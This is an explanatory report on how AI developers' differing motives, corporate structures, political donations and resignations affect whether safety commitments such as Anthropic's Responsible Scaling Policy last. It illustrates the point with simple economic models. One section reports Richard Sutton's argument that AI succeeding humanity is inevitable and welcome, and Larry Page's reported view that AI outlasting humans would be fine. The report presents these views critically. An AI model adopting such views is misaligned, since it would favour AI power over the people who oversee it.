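# How differing personal motives among AI developers affect the durability of safety commitments

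## What is a safety commitment, and what makes one last?

A safety commitment is an AI developer's stated promise to do or refrain from something to limit harm from its systems. In September 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' dangers. In February 2026, as rivals raced to release their own models, it rewrote the policy containing that promise so that it could decide at its own discretion whether to pause.

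Other promises have fared better, some of them under heavy pressure. The people who made these promises wanted advanced AI for different reasons: to avert a catastrophe, to speed up science, to get rich, to hold power or keep it from someone else, or to put their country ahead. Those differences may explain some broken promises, but competition, an honest change of mind about the risks, or personal conflict between founders can also lead people to break one. A broken promise alone is therefore weak evidence of what the people who made it wanted.

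### The companies

Most of the promises at issue come from five frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they do not. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns less than a quarter of the shares but still controls the business because it can appoint and remove the directors. Its equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation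 Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), so the foundation also gains financially when the business becomes more valuable.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees, and it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

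The other three have no such purpose built into their legal form. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023. Google DeepMind is now a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's listed parent company. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023 and merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. xAI took the name SpaceXAI that July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026) and has since become SpaceXSI. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg and fellow students started as Facebook in 2004, is an ordinary listed company.

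### Five forms of commitment

The form of a commitment determines who can change the commitment and who can force the company to keep it. The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Whoever made it, at any time | Nobody directly; critics, customers and staff can embarrass the company |
| Company policy | Management and the board | Management and the board, with any reviewers they appoint |
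| Contract | The parties, by agreement | Either party, in court |
| Charter or share right | The board and stockholders by vote, sometimes only with the consent of one class of share | Stockholders with a large enough holding; the holder of the right; for a nonprofit, an attorney general |
| Law | A legislature | Regulators, attorneys general and courts |

The third row is the first in which someone outside the company can compel it to act. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the words had no legal force, as Ortutay noted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), a report for the Associated Press. An investor or a regulator can sometimes sue over a statement that was false when the company made it, but a company that openly changes its mind later hasn't deceived anyone.

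The most important company policies in this field are safety frameworks, published documents that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company will apply. For instance, a framework might commit the company to adding certain filters before it releases a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. It finds that most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to write some of them into law.

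The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows how easily a company can change its own policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. With the second, in October 2024, the company reported several lapses, including a round of safety tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. The new version extended the deadline to six months. The lapse was small, and Anthropic's reason for the change was that rushing makes tests worse, but the company was relaxing a deadline it had itself missed. Anthropic has also used revisions to add checks on itself. Since April 2026, the policy has let an outside body of trustees request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewer, though a later revision could remove that power.

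A contract can protect a safety commitment because neither party can change the terms alone, but that protection ends once both want to drop the commitment. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people in every area), because payments between the two companies depended on whether OpenAI had built it. They dropped the clause in a new deal in April 2026. Safety commitments are supposed to protect the public, but the public is not a party to such agreements and can rarely sue over them.

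Much of the argument about OpenAI and Anthropic concerns their charters, the legal documents that founded them. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which governs both companies, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley whom Ortutay interviewed, uses Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. According to Gadinis, Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors other than the price.

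The directors could have weighed it, but hardly anyone could have made them do so. A director meets the balancing duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The people the company is meant to benefit cannot sue, since the directors owe them no duty. Stockholders can, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares between them or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. Two per cent of that is about $19 billion, so a stock market listing would make the shareholding needed to sue nearly ten thousand times smaller in value, though courts would still apply the same lenient test to the directors' decisions.

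The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, using standards its own board picks. It need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. The company can stop being a public benefit corporation through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and a majority of the voting stock approves. The mission's survival therefore depends more on who chooses the directors than on how the mission is worded.

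That is the reason for share rights, which attach a specific power to a specific share. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds the only share of its class. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its listing, the share pays nothing but generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, loops interprets the pre-listing rules as requiring both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes to convert the share into ordinary stock, so other stockholders could not remove the trust's power on their own. But other parts of a charter can weaken a share right. According to the filing, the founders also get a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the commentator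 Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Law is the only form of safety commitment that a company cannot change by itself, though it can lobby the people who can. A legislature can repeal a law, or write it so loosely that companies decide for themselves what it requires.

The ranking is rough. It measures how many people must agree before a promise changes and whether outsiders can object, but not how precise the promise is. A narrow contract term with a stubborn partner may well outlast a charter that commits a company to benefiting humanity, because a judge can tell when someone has broken the contract.

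### Durability

In the rest of this report, a commitment is durable if it still binds in substance once keeping it becomes a burden to those who could change it.

"In substance" is there because a promise can be weakened without changing its wording. A company that has promised tighter security above some threshold of danger can leave the sentence alone and raise the threshold. The burden of keeping the promise also has to fall on the people with power over it, such as a delayed release, a lost government contract or a team of researchers leaving for a competitor. If a rule inconveniences only customers, the executives have no reason to change it, so its survival shows little.

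Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test for companies like Anthropic comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to apply a more concrete test by finding out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

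A company's clean record of keeping a safety commitment counts for very little if keeping it has never required a sacrifice. Suppose one company would keep its commitment no matter how much it lost, and another would drop it the first time it meant losing a month of sales. Until the commitment threatens a month of sales, both companies will have perfect records, and an observer can't tell from those records which company is which.

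Many safety promises go untested in this way for years because they are conditional. Anthropic's framework once required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, as soon as a model crossed a set threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold. The company admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that the decision rested on more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, because it had promised one when it launched the previous model. Keeping that promise took only modest effort. The more demanding requirement did not yet apply, and Anthropic, which would have to meet it, also decided when it applied.

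A safety commitment can last and still be unwise. A rule written in 2023 about models not yet built may deserve revision, and Anthropic has described its approach as iterative. But outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company changed a rule to correct a mistake or to avoid a burden, because it could publish the same amendment and explanation in either case.

### Motive, belief and incentive

To tell those two companies apart, it helps to distinguish motives, beliefs and incentives, which people often lump together when they talk about "what they really want." A motive is the purpose for which a person wants advanced AI built. A belief is what the person thinks is true about how dangerous the technology is and what would make it safer. An incentive is what the person stands to gain, in pay or otherwise, by acting one way rather than another.

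Two researchers at the same lab may both want, above everything else, to avert a catastrophe. One thinks a pause in training would buy time to make the models safe, while the other thinks it would hand the lead to a developer who cares less about safety. They will vote differently on every proposed pause, and one may end up resigning over it, because they disagree about how other people will behave. Companies make the same kind of forecast. Bloomberg reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Mowshowitz reads the company's later share filing as confirming that it will not slow down on its own.

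Incentives are the easiest of the three to see, which may be why people rely on them so heavily. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in a lawsuit brought by Musk that he had agreed with the original promise to advance AI for everyone's benefit, free from the need for financial returns. He also acknowledged that his stake in the company might now be worth more than $20 billion, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. The stake gives Brockman an incentive, but it doesn't prove what he wanted in 2015 or that he has stopped wanting it. It does give him a reason to find some beliefs more comfortable than others, such as the belief that OpenAI's growth is the surest way to benefit humanity. Kreps raises a similar worry with Ortutay, describing a Silicon Valley bubble whose members sincerely think their work is for humanity's good and so may never ask how anyone would measure it.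 Money and surroundings can change what people believe without their noticing any change in their aims.

The timing of a change to a safety commitment does not show the motive behind it. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $4 billion and no longer had it at $380 billion. The post rightly does not claim that one caused the other. Over the same period, the models became far more capable and competition grew far stiffer, so the sequence fits greed, a revised view of the risks, and fear of falling behind about equally well.

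Better evidence comes from cases where people or companies act against their financial incentives, such as a researcher who gives up shares that would have been worth millions, or a company that loses a contract because it will not drop a restriction. Such cases show that a motive or a belief outweighed the money, but not which one. To tell which, one needs to know what the person said about AI before there was much money in it, and the founders of these companies said a great deal about it then.

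## What do the people building advanced AI want from it?

People give at least seven reasons for building advanced AI: averting a catastrophe, understanding intelligence, curing disease and making everyone better off, getting rich, holding power or keeping it from a rival, putting their country ahead, and creating a worthy successor to humanity. Most people in the field have several of these reasons and don't have to choose between them until two conflict. For example, the same person may well want both to avert a catastrophe and to have a cancer drug this decade, and a promise to delay a dangerous model serves the first aim but works against the second.

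### Seven motives

Wanting to avert a catastrophe seems like a reason to stay out of the AI industry. Mark Zuckerberg makes roughly this point in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, where he writes that he cannot see why people who expect AI to destroy most jobs and make humans largely irrelevant "would rush to build that future". The usual answer is that someone will build it regardless, so careful people should be among the leaders, where they can study the most capable models and influence the rules. That answer depends on a forecast that a careful developer won't add more risk by speeding up the race than it removes by being careful.

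In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he most fears authoritarian governments, above all China's, building more powerful AI than the United States and using it to gain "permanent military superiority" or to repress their own people. His next concerns are cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with "serious alignment problems", meaning roughly that they act in ways their developers did not intend. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also named AI companies as a risk, and conceded that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say.

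Other people mainly want to know how intelligence works. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. According to Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), he thinks researchers should aim to understand intelligence "well enough to create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". He also has views about humanity's place in the universe, but BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he calls philosophy a hobby and says he spends his days "in the scientific trenches" programming algorithms.

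Curing disease is probably the easiest motive to defend in public. Axios describes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as focused on cures and scientific discovery while Musk was preoccupied with the power Hassabis might gain. Zuckerberg writes that he and Priscilla Chan set out to help scientists "cure or prevent all diseases this century" and now expect that to happen much sooner. A speaker at an OpenAI event in February 2026 hoped more broadly for a world where automation meets "everyone's basic material needs".

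People readily say their rivals are motivated by wealth but rarely say it of themselves. In April 2026, Musk told a jury that he had fallen out with OpenAI's other leaders over their desire to "get rich" from a project meant to serve the public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026). He also argued that the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it from anyone trying to make money on it. He later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

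People building advanced AI more often say they want to keep power from someone else than that they want it themselves, but someone who is sure a rival can't be trusted with a technology easily concludes that he should control it himself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that a "ring of power" dynamic "makes people do crazy things", referring to the idea of "being the one to control AGI" (artificial general intelligence), PC Gamer reported. Axios traces OpenAI's founding largely to Altman and Elon Musk's wish to develop AGI before Google and Demis Hassabis did. Yet Musk later sought majority control of OpenAI for himself, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026).

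A developer can want national advantage for its own sake or as a means to something else. Altman said he wanted "the US to win in AI" and gave no further reason (The National, 2026). Amodei wants America ahead because he fears what authoritarian governments would do with the lead. Both men could support the same policy for years, and the difference in their motives would show only if a deal with China could make everyone safer. Amodei has said that safety testing would need to be global to work, which means even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part.

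A few people think that AI may rightly take over from humanity. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that nobody can make humanity act as one, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

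None of those steps shows that the outcome would be good, and Sutton accepts that it might not be. He welcomes it for separate reasons. He considers understanding minds a triumph for science, ranks designed intelligence among the four great stages of the universe, and thinks humanity's record is poor enough to make change attractive. Patel accepted the four steps but, unlike Sutton, was not comforted by thinking of AIs as humanity's offspring. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton suggested that any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with it being inevitable.

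In *The future of AI*, a talk summary, Sutton opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and asks people to meet AI with courage and pride. Someone who believes that would have little reason to keep a safety commitment meant to leave humans in charge.

Google co-founder Larry Page went further than Sutton, according to Musk's testimony in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult. But this is only Musk's side of a private conversation, recalled about eleven years later while he was suing the company he had helped to found. OpenAI's lawyer told the same jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power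 struggle.

### Three public statements in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. It had open weights, meaning anyone could download, run and modify it. American officials considered restricting such models, and three chief executives responded publicly within two weeks.

On 24 July, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia promoted *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an Nvidia letter signed by 25 companies and organisations. The signatories argue that America will lead by spreading AI through its factories, hospitals and farms. They also think open models are safer in important ways, because many people can inspect and repair them and because a few closed systems would be "single points of failure".

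Amodei did not sign. On 27 July he wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models and that harmless ones were "a public good". He disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He asked for tighter controls on chips, mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

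Zuckerberg followed on 28 July with a *Wall Street Journal* article in which he called "balance of power" the foundation of safety, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). His longer August essay explains the idea with a thought experiment. One person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. The comparison holds where attack and defence are roughly matched, which may not be true of Amodei's virus example. Zuckerberg himself says that biological risk calls for more humility.

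The three men's stated ends are closer than their quarrel suggests. All of them want the United States to lead, and all of them say they want AI to be safe. Amodei and Zuckerberg even share a fear of concentrated power, though Amodei worries most about authoritarian states and Zuckerberg about any small group, including rival labs. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* calls the statements "competing theories of danger", which seems right to me only in part, 

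since Zuckerberg also differs from Amodei about what AI is for. He puts individuals' power to pursue their own aims first and denies that any single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. Amodei puts the prevention of a disaster first.

Each position also suits the company behind it. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. None of the letter's first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Zuckerberg defends distillation, and Chan and Ortutay (2026) point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Meta has struggled to keep up with the rivals whose models it might learn from. They quote Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future, who supports open models but thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used its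 models. PPC Land adds that Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising, the source of nearly all Meta's revenue.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". His opposition to a ban is some evidence for that claim, since Anthropic might have gained from one, but the evidence is limited because the chip controls and distillation rules he supports would also hold back competitors.

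Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, signed the letter within days of its release, and 235 companies had signed by the time Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*. Because so many companies with different interests signed, we can infer little from a signature about what any of them wants.

### Political donations

Donations cost more than signatures, and American law makes many of them public. The most revealing donations in 2026 concerned the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. He narrowly lost his primary in June.

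Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund the opposition to Bores through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are political committees that can raise unlimited sums but cannot coordinate their spending with candidates. The network spent about $8.2 million against Bores, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, while groups favouring AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him.

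In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, written for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) matched donors to employers using federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The table gives the main sums from their analysis, except for the Brockmans' figure, which comes from Fearn. Guardrails Alliance, Dream NYC and Public First are super PACs that favour AI regulation, and all three supported Bores directly or through other committees. Scott Wiener, a California legislator, wrote AI safety bills of his own before running for Congress.

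| Donors | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 2 OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 |
| 1 OpenAI employee | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| 16 OpenAI employees | Bores campaign | $86,000 |
| 17 OpenAI employees | Wiener campaign | $93,000 |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| 5 Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2 million |
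| 1 Anthropic employee | Dream NYC | $790,000 |
| 45 Anthropic employees | Bores campaign | $254,000 |
| 34 Anthropic employees | Wiener campaign | about $200,000 |
| 1 Google DeepMind employee | Public First | $250,000 |
| 4 Google DeepMind employees | Wiener campaign | about $19,000 |

Pho and Waldron put the Brockmans' giving at $50 million, including donations to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. They found no other OpenAI employee who gave as much. Altman gave $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who had introduced an AI security bill.

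WIRED first reported the gifts to Guardrails Alliance on 15 July. Its figures, which Fearn relays, are slightly higher, with seven current OpenAI employees giving more than $215,000. The filings list $200,000 from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, and $5,000 from Gabriel Wu, a researcher. The committee told WIRED about two more gifts of $5,000 and at least three further donors, whose names would appear in later filings.

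The OpenAI gifts are more informative because those employees gave money to oppose a cause their own president was funding. Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. But the donors may have risked less than it seems. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Pho and Waldron that such employees are hard to replace and presumably have job security.

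Anthropic's staff donated to the same side as Amodei. They may have shared his fears, wanted to please him, or thought that regulation would help a company in which they held shares. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, a related group, according to the election database of Transformer, an AI policy publication. Fortune (2026) reported that Josh Vlasto, co-leader of Leading the Future, said Anthropic, its investors and groups it funds had spent millions to get Bores elected to Congress.

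The donations also come from very few people. Cerón Uribe alone supplied $400,000 of the $405,000 that OpenAI employees gave to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC. In an earlier count of direct gifts to campaigns, Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees and more than $300,000 from OpenAI employees by the end of March 2026. The Anthropic donors gave over $12,500 each on average, which implies there were only about 70 of them. Many of the largest OpenAI donors appeared to work on safety, so their gifts are weak evidence of what the rest of the company wants.

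Filings also leave out individual donors whose gifts don't reach $200, and they sometimes list the wrong employer. Transformer found $17,500 listed under OpenAI from a donor who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Foreign citizens without permanent residence cannot legally give, which excludes many researchers. And an employee who agrees with Brockman has little reason to add $5,000 to the couple's $25 million, so the lack of such gifts doesn't show that nobody agrees with him.

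Even a perfect record of donations would show donors' views about regulation more directly than their motives. Leading the Future says it supports federal rules and opposes those that would stifle innovation. So Brockman and his employees might want the same things from AI but disagree about which laws would secure them. Party loyalty may matter too, since Fortune notes that much of the industry is traditionally Democratic. But party loyalty explains gifts to Bores better than gifts to Public First, which backs candidates of both parties.

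It is also unclear how far Brockman's giving reflects on OpenAI. OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs and that its employees donate in a personal capacity. But a company spokesperson told Transformer that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was consulted when Leading the Future was starting up (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

### Private papers, sacrifices and resignations

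People tend to be franker in private, which is why emails between OpenAI's founders and Brockman's journal became important evidence in Musk's lawsuit. Private papers can mislead too. Lawyers pick the passages that help their client, an email to a co-founder may be as much an attempt to persuade as any speech, and a diary entry can record a passing mood.

Sacrifices can also be interpreted in more than one way. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer suggested that Altman had pursued OpenAI even though it meant giving up "one of the most coveted seats in Silicon Valley", the leadership of the startup investor Y Combinator. An idealist might have made that sacrifice, but so might someone who hoped to gain something bigger, and the interviewer took it as a sign of great ambition.

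An anonymous survey could reach the many employees who never donate, resign or publish an essay. But they could claim any motive without giving anything up, and people are not always honest with themselves about why they took a well-paid job.

People who resign usually give something up, and they often explain why they left. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The State of AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Coxon added that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt".

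Coxon's departure is good evidence that he feared a catastrophe, but no evidence that those who stayed did not. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one of his colleagues responded by putting the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The two appear to have shared a fear but reached opposite conclusions about whether to keep working at Anthropic.

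## How can mixed motives weaken or protect a commitment?

People who want different things from AI can still back the same safety commitment. Their differences matter when the commitment becomes hard to keep or its wording does not settle a case. The outcome then depends on who remains to defend the commitment and how many people must agree to change it. Most of the theory comes from economists and political scientists writing about schools, hospitals and parliaments, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy.

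### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

In his 1995 article "Incompletely Theorized Agreements," the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used that phrase for cases where people agree on what to do but not on why. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think humans owe it to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all support the same law without settling who is right.

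An AI company might have a rule that outside testers must check whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before it goes on sale. A researcher backs the rule because she fears a pandemic, the company's lawyer because he fears lawsuits, and the head of sales because he wants hospitals to trust the product. If a new law shields the company from lawsuits, the lawyer loses interest, but the other two still have their reasons to support the rule. If all three had cared only about lawsuits, the new law would have left the rule with no support from any of them.

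Suppose the testers find that a new model gives modest help with such weapons, and that a rival's free model already gives the same help. The rule required a check, and the company has done one. The researcher wants to hold the model back anyway. The lawyer thinks no court would punish the company for offering what anyone can download, and the head of sales wants to ask the hospitals. They never had to agree on the rule's purpose, so they can't use it to settle the dispute. More precise wording would help only in cases someone foresaw, and trying to write it might have exposed the disagreement early enough to prevent any rule from being adopted.

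### When a rule costs more than it is worth

A member of a group supports a rule as long as they value it more than what they give up for it. Any common scale works for comparing the two, such as how many weeks of delay the person would accept.

The value a person puts on a safety rule depends on both her motive and her belief about how well the rule works. Suppose a researcher puts a value of 1,000 on avoiding a catastrophe and thinks the rule lowers its probability by one percentage point. The rule is then worth 10 to her. If she comes to think the reduction is only 0.4 points, the rule is worth 4, even though she wants to avoid the catastrophe as much as before.

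At a hypothetical company, all 100 staff vote on a safety rule. The 40 committed staff support it if it costs no more than 10, the 35 moderate staff if it costs no more than 4, and the 25 lukewarm staff if it costs no more than 1.

| Cost of the rule | Staff in favour | Staff against | If a simple majority can repeal it | If repeal needs two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | Survives | Survives |
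| 3 | 75 | 25 | Survives | Survives |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | Repealed | Survives |
| 12 | 0 | 100 | Repealed | Repealed |

Each person's motives and beliefs stay the same from row to row. At a cost of 3, an outsider would see that three-quarters of the staff support the rule, but could easily miss that nearly half of those supporters would drop it at a cost of 6.

Suppose the staff of a second company all value the rule at 5.65, the average in the mixed company. At a cost of 5, this uniform company keeps the rule unanimously, while the mixed company has 60 people against it and repeals it if a simple majority is enough. At a cost of 6, everyone in the uniform company wants the rule gone, so it is repealed under any voting threshold. The mixed company keeps it under the two-thirds requirement, because 40 people still care enough to block repeal. In this example, mixed motives make the rule easier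 to repeal where a bare majority decides and harder to repeal where a minority can block. That protection requires a large enough minority. If only 30 staff were committed instead of 40, leaving 70 against the rule at a cost of 6, repeal would pass under either threshold.

AI companies rarely put safety rules to a staff vote, but the same arithmetic applies to votes by directors, counted by seat, or by stockholders, counted by share.

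Mixed motives also leave room for bargaining, because people object to different sacrifices. Someone eager to release models quickly may hate a month's delay but hardly notice losing 5% of the company's computing power. A safety team that asks for computing power may therefore get a lot of it with little resistance. The computing power is useful, but an outsider can learn little from this concession about whether the company would honour a promise to delay a release.

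### Who leaves and who joins

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a declining organisation can leave or object from within, and that leaving often undermines objecting. The people who care most about quality would be the most effective critics, but they are also likely to leave first if they have a better alternative. When a public school gets worse, for example, the parents who care most about education may move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by keeping such people longer, and that a believable threat to leave could make managers listen.

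Suppose 20 of the invented company's 40 committed staff resign while the rule costs 6. The 60 opponents then make up 75% of the remaining 80 staff, so they can repeal the rule even under the two-thirds requirement. Ten resignations would have been enough, since 60 out of 90 is exactly two-thirds. Each person who leaves might reasonably think that one vote makes no difference, which is true for the first nine but not for the tenth.

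If the same 20 people leave earlier, when the rule's burden is only 3, 55 of the remaining 80 staff still back it. The company looks about as committed as before, but it has lost the people who would have saved the rule once the burden reached 6.

Departures can also strengthen a rule. If 20 of its opponents left for a less cautious competitor instead, the remaining 80 people would split 40 to 40 at a cost of 6, and even a simple majority requirement would protect the rule. Management may keep a rule it dislikes if replacing the people who would resign if it were dropped would cost more than keeping it.

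Hiring affects a commitment as much as departures do. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, by Besley and Ghatak, models employers and workers who care about a mission as well as money. In the model, a worker's effort equals the bonus for success plus the satisfaction success would bring, so satisfaction replaces bonus pay one for one.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to an employer. A worker who shares the employer's mission gets 0.3 of satisfaction from it, and one who prefers a different mission gets 0.1. If neither has a well-paid alternative, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between its own valuation and the worker's. The worker who shares the mission then gets a bonus of 0.15 and puts in effort of 0.45, while the other gets a bonus of 0.25 and puts in 0.35. The employer pays the second worker a larger bonus for less effort. Besley and Ghatak show that workers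 and employers who are free to choose will end up with partners who share their aims. An employer can also adopt a compromise mission, which gets more effort than insisting on its own, though less than real agreement would.

This sorting can protect a safety rule even from an employer interested mainly in money. Suppose dropping the rule would raise the value of success to the employer from 0.6 to 0.7 but cut the worker's satisfaction from 0.3 to 0.15. The employer's return in the model depends on the sum of the two, which would fall from 0.9 to 0.85, so the employer keeps the rule. The same reasoning applies equally to a bad rule that staff believe in, and Besley and Ghatak use it to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovation.

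The same mechanism can work against the original mission under new leadership. If a new head imposes a different mission, staff lose motivation at first. But as some leave and others join, the organisation fills with people who prefer the new mission and will resist a return to the old one.

Rising pay elsewhere can weaken a safety commitment even if the developer's mission stays the same. When ordinary for-profit employers become more productive, mission-driven ones eventually have to offer larger bonuses to keep their people. Besley and Ghatak cite research on American nonprofit hospitals, where top managers' pay became more closely tied to economic performance as competition increased. At an AI company that pays its staff partly in shares, larger awards would mean that employees stand to lose more from a delayed release. Some would then stop supporting a delay, even though they wanted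 the same things from AI as before. Their model takes people's motivation as given, so it does not show whether the money would also change what they want.

### Limits on profit

A founder who promises to put safety first may be tempted to cut corners later, after customers have paid and staff have relocated to join. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, study this problem for any quality that buyers care about but could not prove in court. They argue that a founder can make the promise believable by giving up the right to take profits out of the firm.

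Suppose cutting a corner would save an organization $100, but the guilt or lost reputation would be as bad for the person running it as losing $70. The owner of an ordinary company can keep the $100, so she comes out $30 ahead. The founder of a nonprofit can spend the money only on things like a nicer office or longer holidays. If those are worth 60 cents on the dollar to her, she would gain $60 and lose $70, so she doesn't cut the corner, even if she is no more virtuous than the company owner.

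Glaeser and Shleifer show that even a completely selfish founder might choose nonprofit status, because customers will pay more, and donors give more, to a firm with less reason to cheat them. Under their assumptions, founders who care more about quality are more likely to choose it, so the choice is weak evidence of idealism.

The promise is believable only if the founder cannot convert the firm later and collect the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer considered American nonprofit status "a pretty credible commitment" because the law restricts what happens to the money when, for example, a nonprofit hospital becomes for-profit, though they acknowledged that some abuses occur.

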